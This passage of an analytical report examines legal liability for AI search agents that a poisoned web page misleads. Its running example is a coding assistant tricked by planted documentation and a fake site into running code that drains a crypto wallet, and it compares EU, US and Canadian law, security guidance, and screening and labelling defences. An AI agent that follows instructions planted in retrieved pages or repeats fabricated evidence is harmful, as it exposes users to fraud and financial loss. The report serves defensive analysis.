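The search providers' standard contracts, which mostly disclaim responsibility for results, would probably not satisfy Article 25(4). The loan agent's provider might need to know which pages its search supplier screens out, and to run tests that Brave's and Microsoft's terms currently restrict. But the article lets the two companies decide which of them screens the results. The European Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

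The rule exempts tools and components that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence, so it would not apply to the makers of open-source frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex for the code they publish that way. It does not exempt general-purpose models, even open ones.

A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what a general-purpose system is for. If a lender turned a ready-made search assistant into a credit-scoring tool, the lender would take on the provider's duties. The assistant's original provider would have to share technical documentation and known failure modes and give the lender access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system.

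### Compensation for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 gives injured people a right to compensation without requiring them to prove that a company was careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country is late, its consumers may have to rely on the older rules until it acts, because a directive does not normally give one private party a claim against another before national law implements it.

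The directive explicitly treats software as a product. The small company would count as the manufacturer of the coding assistant, and an injured user could claim against it even though a third party's attack contributed to the harm. The company could not exclude this liability by contract.

A supplier can be liable too. The directive counts a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, which seems to include a search service inside a search assistant. The user could sue the search provider if the search service was defective, made the assistant defective and was within the small company's control. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product remains liable for the product's defects.

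The user's claim could still fail because the directive does not cover purely financial loss, which probably includes a stolen cryptocurrency balance. The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work. The claim would be much stronger if the fraudulent code had wiped the user's family photos instead.

The other problem is that the directive's explanatory text excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that its assistant's false answer was just information. The user could reply that the software was defective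 because it lacked reasonable protection against hostile pages. That argument is easier to make about an agent that runs a planted command than about one that only repeats a false claim.

### AI search and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) protects intermediaries from liability for material that other people publish. A hosting company is not liable for a customer's illegal page if it did not know about the page, or removed it promptly after finding out. Search engines can also qualify, although the act does not specify which of its categories they fall under.

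Search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to public health. The European Commission placed Google Search and Bing in this category in 2023. The AI Act's explanatory text suggests that an AI chatbot could count as a search engine under the DSA if it searches the whole web and combines what it finds into one answer. A user may claim compensation for a loss caused by a breach of the DSA, but it would be hard to show that a flaw in a company-wide risk assessment led to a particular bad answer.

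LG München I had to decide whether the protection for intermediaries extends to Google's AI Overviews. Two related publishing companies in Munich had complained about the overview that appeared when users searched for one of their names together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview linked the publishers to subscription traps and to unrelated companies. On 28 May 2026 the court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

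The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because Google's AI had reworded and organised the material and added advice on what victims should do. Above all, the overview contained claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. Its main source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The court therefore denied Google the DSA's protection for hosts. It also refused to apply an older German rule, under which a search engine has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation.

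Google argued that users know they should check AI answers and can follow the links. The court rejected this argument because the overview made complete sense without the links and gave users no reason to doubt it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every source. The court's reasoning fits the evidence that few people open the sources.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the court's theory of liability more unusual than the falsehood. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with another German decision and finds that, under both, the protection for search engines applies only in a limited way, if at all, when people understand an AI output as the provider's own statement. The ruling is not final, and ASIS International reports that Google plans to appeal.

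The ruling would help the coding assistant's user less than it might seem, because the court thought Google could check an overview against the pages behind it. That check would have exposed the error about the publishers, but it would not catch an answer that accurately repeats fraudulent documentation. The court might still treat such an answer as the company's own statement, since the company's AI wrote it.

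The false statements were also about the publishers themselves, who asked the court only for an order to stop the statements. German law allows such an order without proof of fault. A user who wants compensation for following false advice is in a weaker position, because the main German rule on negligence covers harm to things like health and property but not purely financial loss. The user would probably do better with a contract claim against the small company that sold the assistant.

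### Does Section 230 protect an AI summary?

In the United States, a user who sued would first have to overcome Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from most claims over other people's content. A court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", which the law defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The dispute over AI search is about whether a company becomes partly responsible for information when its model rewrites it.

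An AI company could argue that Section 230 protects its summaries because a summary is a longer version of a search snippet. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google snippet had placed a man's name next to a phrase about indecency with a child, which came from an unrelated case in the same document. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because another site had supplied the text and Google's software had only excerpted it.

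The argument against protection is that a model generates its own wording and can produce a claim that appears in no source. Business Law Today's *Beyond the Search Bar* (2024) raised the possibility that AI search engines count as content providers and face more liability than older search engines. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* (2026) goes further and argues that Section 230 doesn't protect chatbots.

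Legal protection may depend largely on how closely the answer follows its source. The coding assistant's developer would have a strong claim to protection if the assistant quoted the fraudulent documentation, a weaker one if it paraphrased the documentation accurately, and a weak one if it invented a recommendation that none of the pages contained. A company could therefore have the best defence when evidence manipulation succeeds and its model accurately repeats a scammer's lie. The search provider would usually have a stronger claim than the company whose model writes the answer, because it supplies extracts from other people's pages. That claim weakens if the provider sends a machine-generated summary, as Tavily does by default.

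Two rulings on fraudulent advertisements are closer to the user's situation, because people had lost money. The law firm Finnegan reports that on 24 March 2026 the same federal judge in California reached different conclusions about Section 230 in two cases against Meta. In *Bouck*, the judge allowed claims that Meta had helped scammers create their ads. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains the theory that generative AI tools can make a platform a "creator" of unlawful content. It also notes that the judge had to assume the victims' allegations were true, and that other courts need not follow the decision. Meta's tools allegedly helped the scammers themselves, whereas a search agent has no relationship with the author of a false page.

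An authoritative answer may take years. In August 2026, Judge Nguyen (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that the court could not yet hear Meta's appeals against rulings that denied the company Section 230 immunity. In the western states this court covers, a company that loses the immunity argument early will usually have to continue with the case before it can appeal. Some companies may settle first, which would leave the question open.

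### Where the American lawsuits stand

Most American lawsuits over AI answers are defamation claims by the people or companies the answers describe. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes one by Wolf River Electric. Customers cancelled contracts with the company after Google searches led them to believe that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The state had never sued it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled only on which court should hear the case, deciding that Google had waited too long to move it out of state court.

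Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault. Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026. Her opinion does not discuss Section 230. For this stage of the case, Google accepted that an AI output can be defamatory, but argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that the statements harmed him, that anyone else read them, or that Google acted with "actual malice". A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible for a statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

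At this stage, Delaware law required Judge Adams to ask only whether Starbuck's account was possible. She therefore accepted, as an allegation, even the AI's output that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Starbuck also claims that the AI invented its sources, and if it did, his case is not about a poisoned search result either.

The lawsuits have not settled how warnings affect liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had shown the user disclaimers about false output. Google cited that ruling in its defense against Starbuck, but Adams noted that the Georgia court had decided the case on evidence. She would not consider Google's disclaimers without knowing what they said and who had seen them.

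Complaints to Google matter in both Starbuck's case and the Munich one. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department before the 22 statements appeared, which could help him prove that Google knew about the problem. The Munich publishers had reported the false overview by email and through Google's form. A person can complain about a false statement that keeps appearing, but someone who loses money to a new scam page usually has no chance to warn the company first.

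Another defamation case, in federal court in Illinois, concerns an AI Overview that allegedly described a man as serving a life sentence for murder. According to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025), a motion to dismiss the case was pending in November 2025. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, an IT company's blog post on the Munich ruling, states that no US court has decided whether Section 230 protects a search company when its own AI creates a defamatory statement, and none of the rulings described here contradicts that.

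Even without Section 230, the coding assistant's user could not sue for defamation, because the false documentation was not about the user. The user might claim negligent misrepresentation, which in many states covers financial loss when a business carelessly supplies false information to guide somebody's transaction. That claim could be hard to win, judging by *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat, and in 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. An AI developer could compare itself to that publisher. The user could answer that the publisher only printed someone else's book, while the assistant wrote its own answer to one person's question.

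### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Canada has no federal statute like Section 230, and a Canadian tribunal has made a company pay for its chatbot's mistake. In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that correctly stated that the discount was not available after travel. When Moffatt applied, the airline refused.

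In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer, Moffatt, CA$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, because the chatbot on its website had given him wrong information. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another.

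Moffatt's claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. A person generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. This type of claim covers financial loss, so it suits the coding assistant's user better than the EU's product liability rules do. Moffatt could also bring the claim against the company he had dealt with, without first working out who had supplied the chatbot.

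The false statement in the Air Canada case concerned the airline's own policy and did not come from a poisoned search result. The airline could have checked the chatbot's answer against its own website, but the maker of a coding assistant has no similar page to check which library is genuine. A tribunal would have to decide how much screening a careful company should do, given that filters miss many convincing pages. It could also find it unreasonable for a programmer to rely on the answer and run unfamiliar code with access to a main wallet. The tribunal that decided the Air Canada case deals mainly with small claims, and other courts do not have to follow its decisions.

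### What official guidance asks of each party

No statute requires the small company to follow the security guidance described here, but a court could use it to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, so it may affect who pays. Three widely used sources of such guidance are OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

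| Source | Against planted instructions | Against false evidence | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Mark outside text, filter inputs and outputs, limit permissions, and have a person approve risky actions | Retrieve verified information, cross-check answers and explain their limits to users | Application developer |
| NIST | Assume that attacks are possible and restrict how models meet untrusted data | Review sources and citations, and set quality requirements for suppliers | Any organisation that builds or uses the system |
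| NCSC | Use ordinary software to limit what the system can do | Little specific advice | Component suppliers and application developers |

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications includes prompt injection and misinformation as separate entries. To reduce misinformation, OWASP recommends RAG with verified information from trusted databases. This makes sense for a company's own manuals, but an agent that searches the open web can follow the advice only if somebody has already vetted what it finds.

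NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI recommends that organisations put quality and security requirements into their contracts with suppliers. A small company that buys search on standard terms may be unable to negotiate such requirements. NIST also recommends checking the sources and citations in a system's output, both before release and during use. The Brackenfix recommendation would pass that check unless the reviewer also asked who wrote the cited pages.

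NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning acknowledges that current defences do not fully protect against planted instructions. It suggests that designers separate models with different permissions, or let models reach untrusted data only through narrow interfaces. CaMeL and FIDES work this way.

The NCSC puts more responsibility on suppliers. In 2023 it joined its American counterpart and agencies from other countries in publishing guidelines on secure AI development. Under the guidelines, providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users often cannot see or understand the risks well enough to deal with them. Providers should also make the safest setting the default and tell customers about any remaining risks. A model developer clearly supplies an AI component, but a search provider's plain search service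 might not count as one.

The NCSC's approach suits hosted search, where the customer cannot read the pages, but it conflicts with the providers' contracts, which leave the vetting to the customer. In his advice for the same agency, David C gives the application developer the separate job of limiting what the agent can do.

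## Which party is best placed to vet retrieved content?

Experts and contracts assign the vetting of retrieved content to different parties. Pridgen, of the search company You.com, wants retrieval systems to filter pages before a model reads them. David C of the NCSC wants application developers to limit what an agent can do after reading them. Tavily's contract leaves all the vetting to the customer. These arrangements can be compared using two older ideas. Under a principle from the economics of accidents, the job goes to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, while under one from computer networking it goes to whoever knows what the information is for.

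### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

The economic idea, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, is to minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book on the theory of accident law in fifty years and credits it with the term "cheapest cost avoider". For accidents and pollution, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, conclude that minimizing total cost suggests charging the loss to whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

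Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a law journal article, imagine an accident that would cost $100. The person who might cause it could prevent it for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. If the law refuses compensation to victims who skip a worthwhile precaution, the first person may save the $5 and leave the victim to spend $50. The accident doesn't happen, but preventing it costs $45 more than necessary.

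Tavily's contract could have a similar effect. If customers bear every loss from a bad page, Tavily has little reason beyond keeping their business to pay for checks, even if it could run them for a tenth of what customers would spend.

Calabresi and Hirschoff also divide the cost of a precaution by the number of accidents it prevents, so a $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident. This favours vetting by the search provider. If the same fraudulent documentation would reach 1,000 coding assistants, the provider can remove it once instead of leaving 1,000 developers to detect it separately.

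However, the party that can act most cheaply may not know whether acting is worthwhile. Calabresi and Hirschoff look for the party best placed both to weigh the costs and to act on the result, but acknowledge that these may be different people, as they often are in search. The application developer knows whether a wrong answer would waste a minute of the user's time or lose them a lot of money, but the search provider can remove the page from everyone's results. The table applies this reasoning to each party.

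| Party | What it can do cheaply | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Search provider | Compare a page with the rest of the web and remove it for all customers | The user's task and the agent's permissions |
| Framework developer | Write one check or limit that many applications can use | What each application is for |
| Model developer | Train a model once to ignore commands in web pages | The tools and setting of each agent |
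| Application developer | Remove permissions that the product does not need | Patterns across the web and, with some hosted tools, the page text |
| User | Limit the money and data within the agent's reach | Pages that the model read but did not cite |

Different harms are therefore easiest for different parties to prevent. A search provider with its own index is best placed to notice that one company made all three Brackenfix pages, because it could compare their hosting, wording and dates. An application developer can most easily stop a coding assistant from running an install command without approval.

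Model developers have an advantage where one change protects many products. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, argues that they cannot fully anticipate the risks of a particular agent's tools and surroundings. But it finds that some limits, such as those on prohibited content, work more reliably when built into the model than when every developer using it adds separate safeguards. The same reasoning supports training models to ignore commands planted in retrieved content.

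Most application developers could also afford to test how their agent reacts to a bad page. Dong and colleagues estimate that running their 300 test cases on an agent that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash costs $8.53, plus small search fees. Of that, $6.41 pays for test cases and pages that developers can reuse with other agents. Developers would find it much harder to measure how easily a bad page reaches the top of the search results, but a search provider could test this on a private copy of its index.

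### When several parties could prevent the harm

Holding only the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost liable could weaken everyone else's precautions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accidents to AI and warns that, where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it. It notes that a person who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the retrieval layer that caused the error is not. The search contracts described earlier have much the same effect.

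*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests considering how well each party can prevent harm and what resources it has to remedy it. A large model developer has far more money to compensate a user than a volunteer who maintains an open-source framework, even if either could have added a check that would have prevented the harm.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) also favours the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. It covers agents that act for people on other companies' platforms, and would make the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the agreed scope. Account holders would be responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings, among other things. That seems fair when a warning is rare and specific, but it would be harsh on someone who had approved dozens of similar requests that day, given how few of Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command.

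If nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost of the harm on whoever can most easily get that party to act. A user has almost no influence over a search provider, and a small developer who buys search on standard terms has only a little more. A model developer that buys search for millions of users could negotiate a contract that requires screening. Smaller customers could still switch providers, but they would need to know which provider screens best, and Tavily forbids its customers to disclose any analysis of its performance.

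Calabresi and Melamed argue that society may care about who ends up richer or poorer, and about other kinds of fairness, as well as cost. So a court could decide that a large company should bear a consumer's loss even though the consumer could easily have avoided it by using a wallet with little money in it.

### Checks that depend on the purpose

The networking principle comes from *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), whose main example is a program that moves a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk, the network carries it in packets, and the second computer writes it to its own disk. Errors can occur at any of these steps, so even a perfect network would prevent only some of them.

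The paper's solution is to check the finished copy. The second computer reads the file back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a number derived from the file's contents. If the number differs from the original file's checksum, the program sends the file again. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that some functions can be provided "completely and correctly" only with the help of the application at the ends of the network. They call this the end-to-end argument.

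"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case in which programmers at M.I.T. relied on a partial check. The university's network checked each packet as it travelled between gateways, the computers that connected local networks. Programmers assumed this made the whole transfer reliable, but nothing protected the data while inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes passed. It corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to check them by hand against old printed listings.

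Like the network, a search provider can make some checks but does not know what the agent will use a page for. Dong and colleagues distinguish unreliable search results from unreliable websites for a related reason. A sponsored page may be accurate but rank highly only because someone paid for the placement. It would help a user who wants the advertised product's specifications but could mislead one who wants an impartial comparison.

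A provider also cannot reject a page just because a stranger wrote it. *APEX* (2026), a proposed defence against planted instructions, points out that a summary of a web page has to depend on the page's content. The defence therefore applies when the agent acts on the outside world.

Witchel (2025), in *End-to-end Arguments in System Design*, quotes the original paper's warning that the end-to-end argument is a guideline and that designers must identify the end points carefully. This is difficult for search because an application developer knows the product's general purpose, but only the user knows why they asked a particular question. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users best understand how they will use an AI system but may not know about weaknesses further up the supply chain, so nobody has all the relevant information. A developer who uses Anthropic's encrypted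 search results cannot compare the answer with the full text behind it.

Search agents also lack a final check as reliable as the one in file transfer. A checksum reveals nearly every corrupted file, but no comparable test can show a coding assistant that Brackenfix is the wrong library. Saltzer and colleagues could treat checks inside the network as a way to save time, because the final check would catch errors those checks missed. In search, a bad page that the provider misses may well become a bad answer, so early screening is more valuable than it was for file transfer.

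Even for file transfers, Saltzer and colleagues thought some early checking was worthwhile. If a network loses one message in 100, the chance that a file of 100 messages arrives complete is only:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An agent that reads many pages has a similar problem. If 4.3% of results are bad, as Dong and colleagues found for low-credibility sites, and bad results are spread evenly, the chance that an agent meets at least one in 50 results is:

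1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵⁰ ≈ 89%

An agent can read a bad page without being misled, and it is less likely to be misled if it also reads good pages. But an agent that reads this much will need some way to deal with bad pages, whatever the search provider does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that applications should restrict the model's authority, keep track of where text came from and verify the output. It rejects both the view that language models are hopelessly insecure and the view that better training will solve the problem.

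### How much a second filter helps

Suppose, as an illustration, that a search provider returns 10,000 results, of which 4.3%, or 430, are bad. The filter that Dong and colleagues tested caught 44.2% of planted pages. At that rate, it would remove about 190 of the bad results and leave 240:

430 × (1 − 0.442) ≈ 240

If the filter also removed 5% of the good results, or about 479, more than two-thirds of everything it removed would be good.

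If a framework developer adds a second filter with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, its value depends on whether the two filters make the same mistakes.

| Arrangement | Bad results left | Good results removed |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 240 | 479 |
| Two filters that flag the same results | 240 | 479 |
| Two filters with independent errors | 134 | 933 |
| Two filters that never flag the same result | 50 | 957 |

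Two filters built on the same language model could easily miss the same pages. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a detector makes an attack harder because the attacker has to deceive both the agent's main model and the detector. But this adds little difficulty if the same page deceives both.

The parties would catch more if they checked for different things. A search provider could look for hidden text and networks of sites with one owner, while the framework looks for commands aimed at the agent's tools. The framework may have less text to examine than the search provider. About 30% of the genuine results that Chen and colleagues stored for their tests had only a snippet, because of paywalls and limits on automated access.

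The 4.3% in this illustration was measured in real Google results and refers mostly to content farms and similar sites. The 44.2% was measured on pages that a model wrote for a test, so the filter might do better or worse on content farms. The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and a lower rate would make screening look much better.

### What browsers and email services do

Browsers already use shared lists, such as Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft's SmartScreen, to warn users who try to open a site listed as dangerous. Once somebody finds a scam and adds it to a list, every browser that uses the list can block it. Calabresi and Hirschoff describe this kind of saving for a device that prevents many accidents.

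But a list covers only the sites somebody has already found. A list with only the first address of the scam behind the stolen wallet would have missed the slightly different address the scam used later.

Email has a longer history of conflict between strangers. Clark, who co-wrote the end-to-end paper, returned to the subject in 2000. According to Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, Clark recognised that the internet now had spammers and other users who might not care about other people's interests.

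Email services combine spam filters with sender authentication, which lets the receiving service check whether a message came from the domain it names. This makes it harder to impersonate a bank, but a scammer can register a new domain and authenticate messages from it, so services still need to filter authenticated messages.

Search providers could check claims of identity in a similar way. The fake DeBank site named DeBank's real domain as its publisher but used a different address, so a simple comparison of the two could have exposed it. The Brackenfix institute would pass this check because it does not impersonate anyone.

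Email services can also put a suspicious message in a spam folder, where the recipient can still find it. When a search provider removes a page from the results it sends to an agent, the developer and user may never know the page existed.

### Objections to screening by search providers

A provider that removes pages will sometimes remove good ones, as the illustration shows. Saltzer and colleagues give two reasons why the drawbacks of putting a function in a shared layer can outweigh the benefits. Applications that don't need the function still bear its overhead, and the shared layer may have too little information to do the job efficiently. For example, a search provider that removes scam pages also withholds them from a fraud investigator who needs them. Chen and colleagues add that wrongly rejecting genuine products can benefit attackers when a category is already full of invented brands.

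Optional filters deal with part of this problem. Tinfoil, for example, lets customers choose whether to scan results for planted instructions. The fraud investigator could turn such a filter off, and a bank could choose a strict setting. But many developers never change default settings, so a filter against malware and known scams should probably be on unless they turn it off.

Screening would also give search companies considerable power over what agents can read. Google and Microsoft sell AI products as well as search, so either could remove a competitor's page and claim it was a security risk. *Delegation Rights* addresses the related problem of platforms shutting out other companies' agents. It proposes holding platforms responsible for "self-preferencing disguised as security enforcement" and for refusing access without logged reasons. A similar rule for search could require providers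 to record each removal and give the site's owner a reason. The reasons would have to be fairly general, because a detailed explanation would help a scammer write a page that passes the screening.

People also disagree about what is true. Dong and colleagues note that real web content often falls into grey areas, such as partly true statements, outdated information not meant to deceive, and pages whose quality depends on what the reader already knows. A search company is poorly placed to settle a dispute about a new medical treatment. It has a much stronger case for removing malware or a site that impersonates a bank, because almost nobody asking an ordinary question wants either.

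Finally, screening could make everyone else less careful. The programmers at M.I.T. trusted a check that covered only part of the data's path. An application developer who reads that Tavily and Pillar Security deliver "only verified" data could make the same mistake and remove an approval step that would have stopped a fraudulent payment. Providers can reduce this danger by stating exactly what they check, such as "We scanned this page for known malware" instead of "verified".

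### Sending labels with the results

A provider could also leave a doubtful page in the results and attach what it knows. Pridgen recommends that retrieval systems either remove hidden text or flag it. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted trust and sensitivity labels for the Model Context Protocol, and Microsoft's FIDES already uses labels for origin and confidentiality inside a framework. A search provider could add facts that a framework cannot easily collect:

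- when somebody registered the domain
- when the provider first found the page and last copied it
- whether the page contains text that a browser would hide
- whether other results appear to have the same owner
- which scans the provider ran, and what they found

These labels would let developers combine the provider's view of the web with their own knowledge of the task. The domain in the wallet theft was about two months old. A novelist's research assistant could ignore the domain's age, while a coding assistant could refuse to put a private key into any program that contacts a domain that new. This rule would delay some honest developers who had just launched a service, but a short delay is acceptable when a mistake could empty a wallet.

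The framework should enforce such a rule in ordinary software, because a label that only adds another sentence to the model's input might help as little as the system-prompt warning that Dong and colleagues tested.

A provider can label a site without judging whether its content is true, but the label can still be wrong. For example, the provider might decide that two sites have the same owner because they use the same hosting company. Facts such as a registration date are safer than verdicts such as "scam" for both the provider and developers, who can apply their own rules to the facts. The Munich publishers took Google to court because an AI Overview had linked them to scams, and a business that lost customers over a mistaken label could bring a similar claim.
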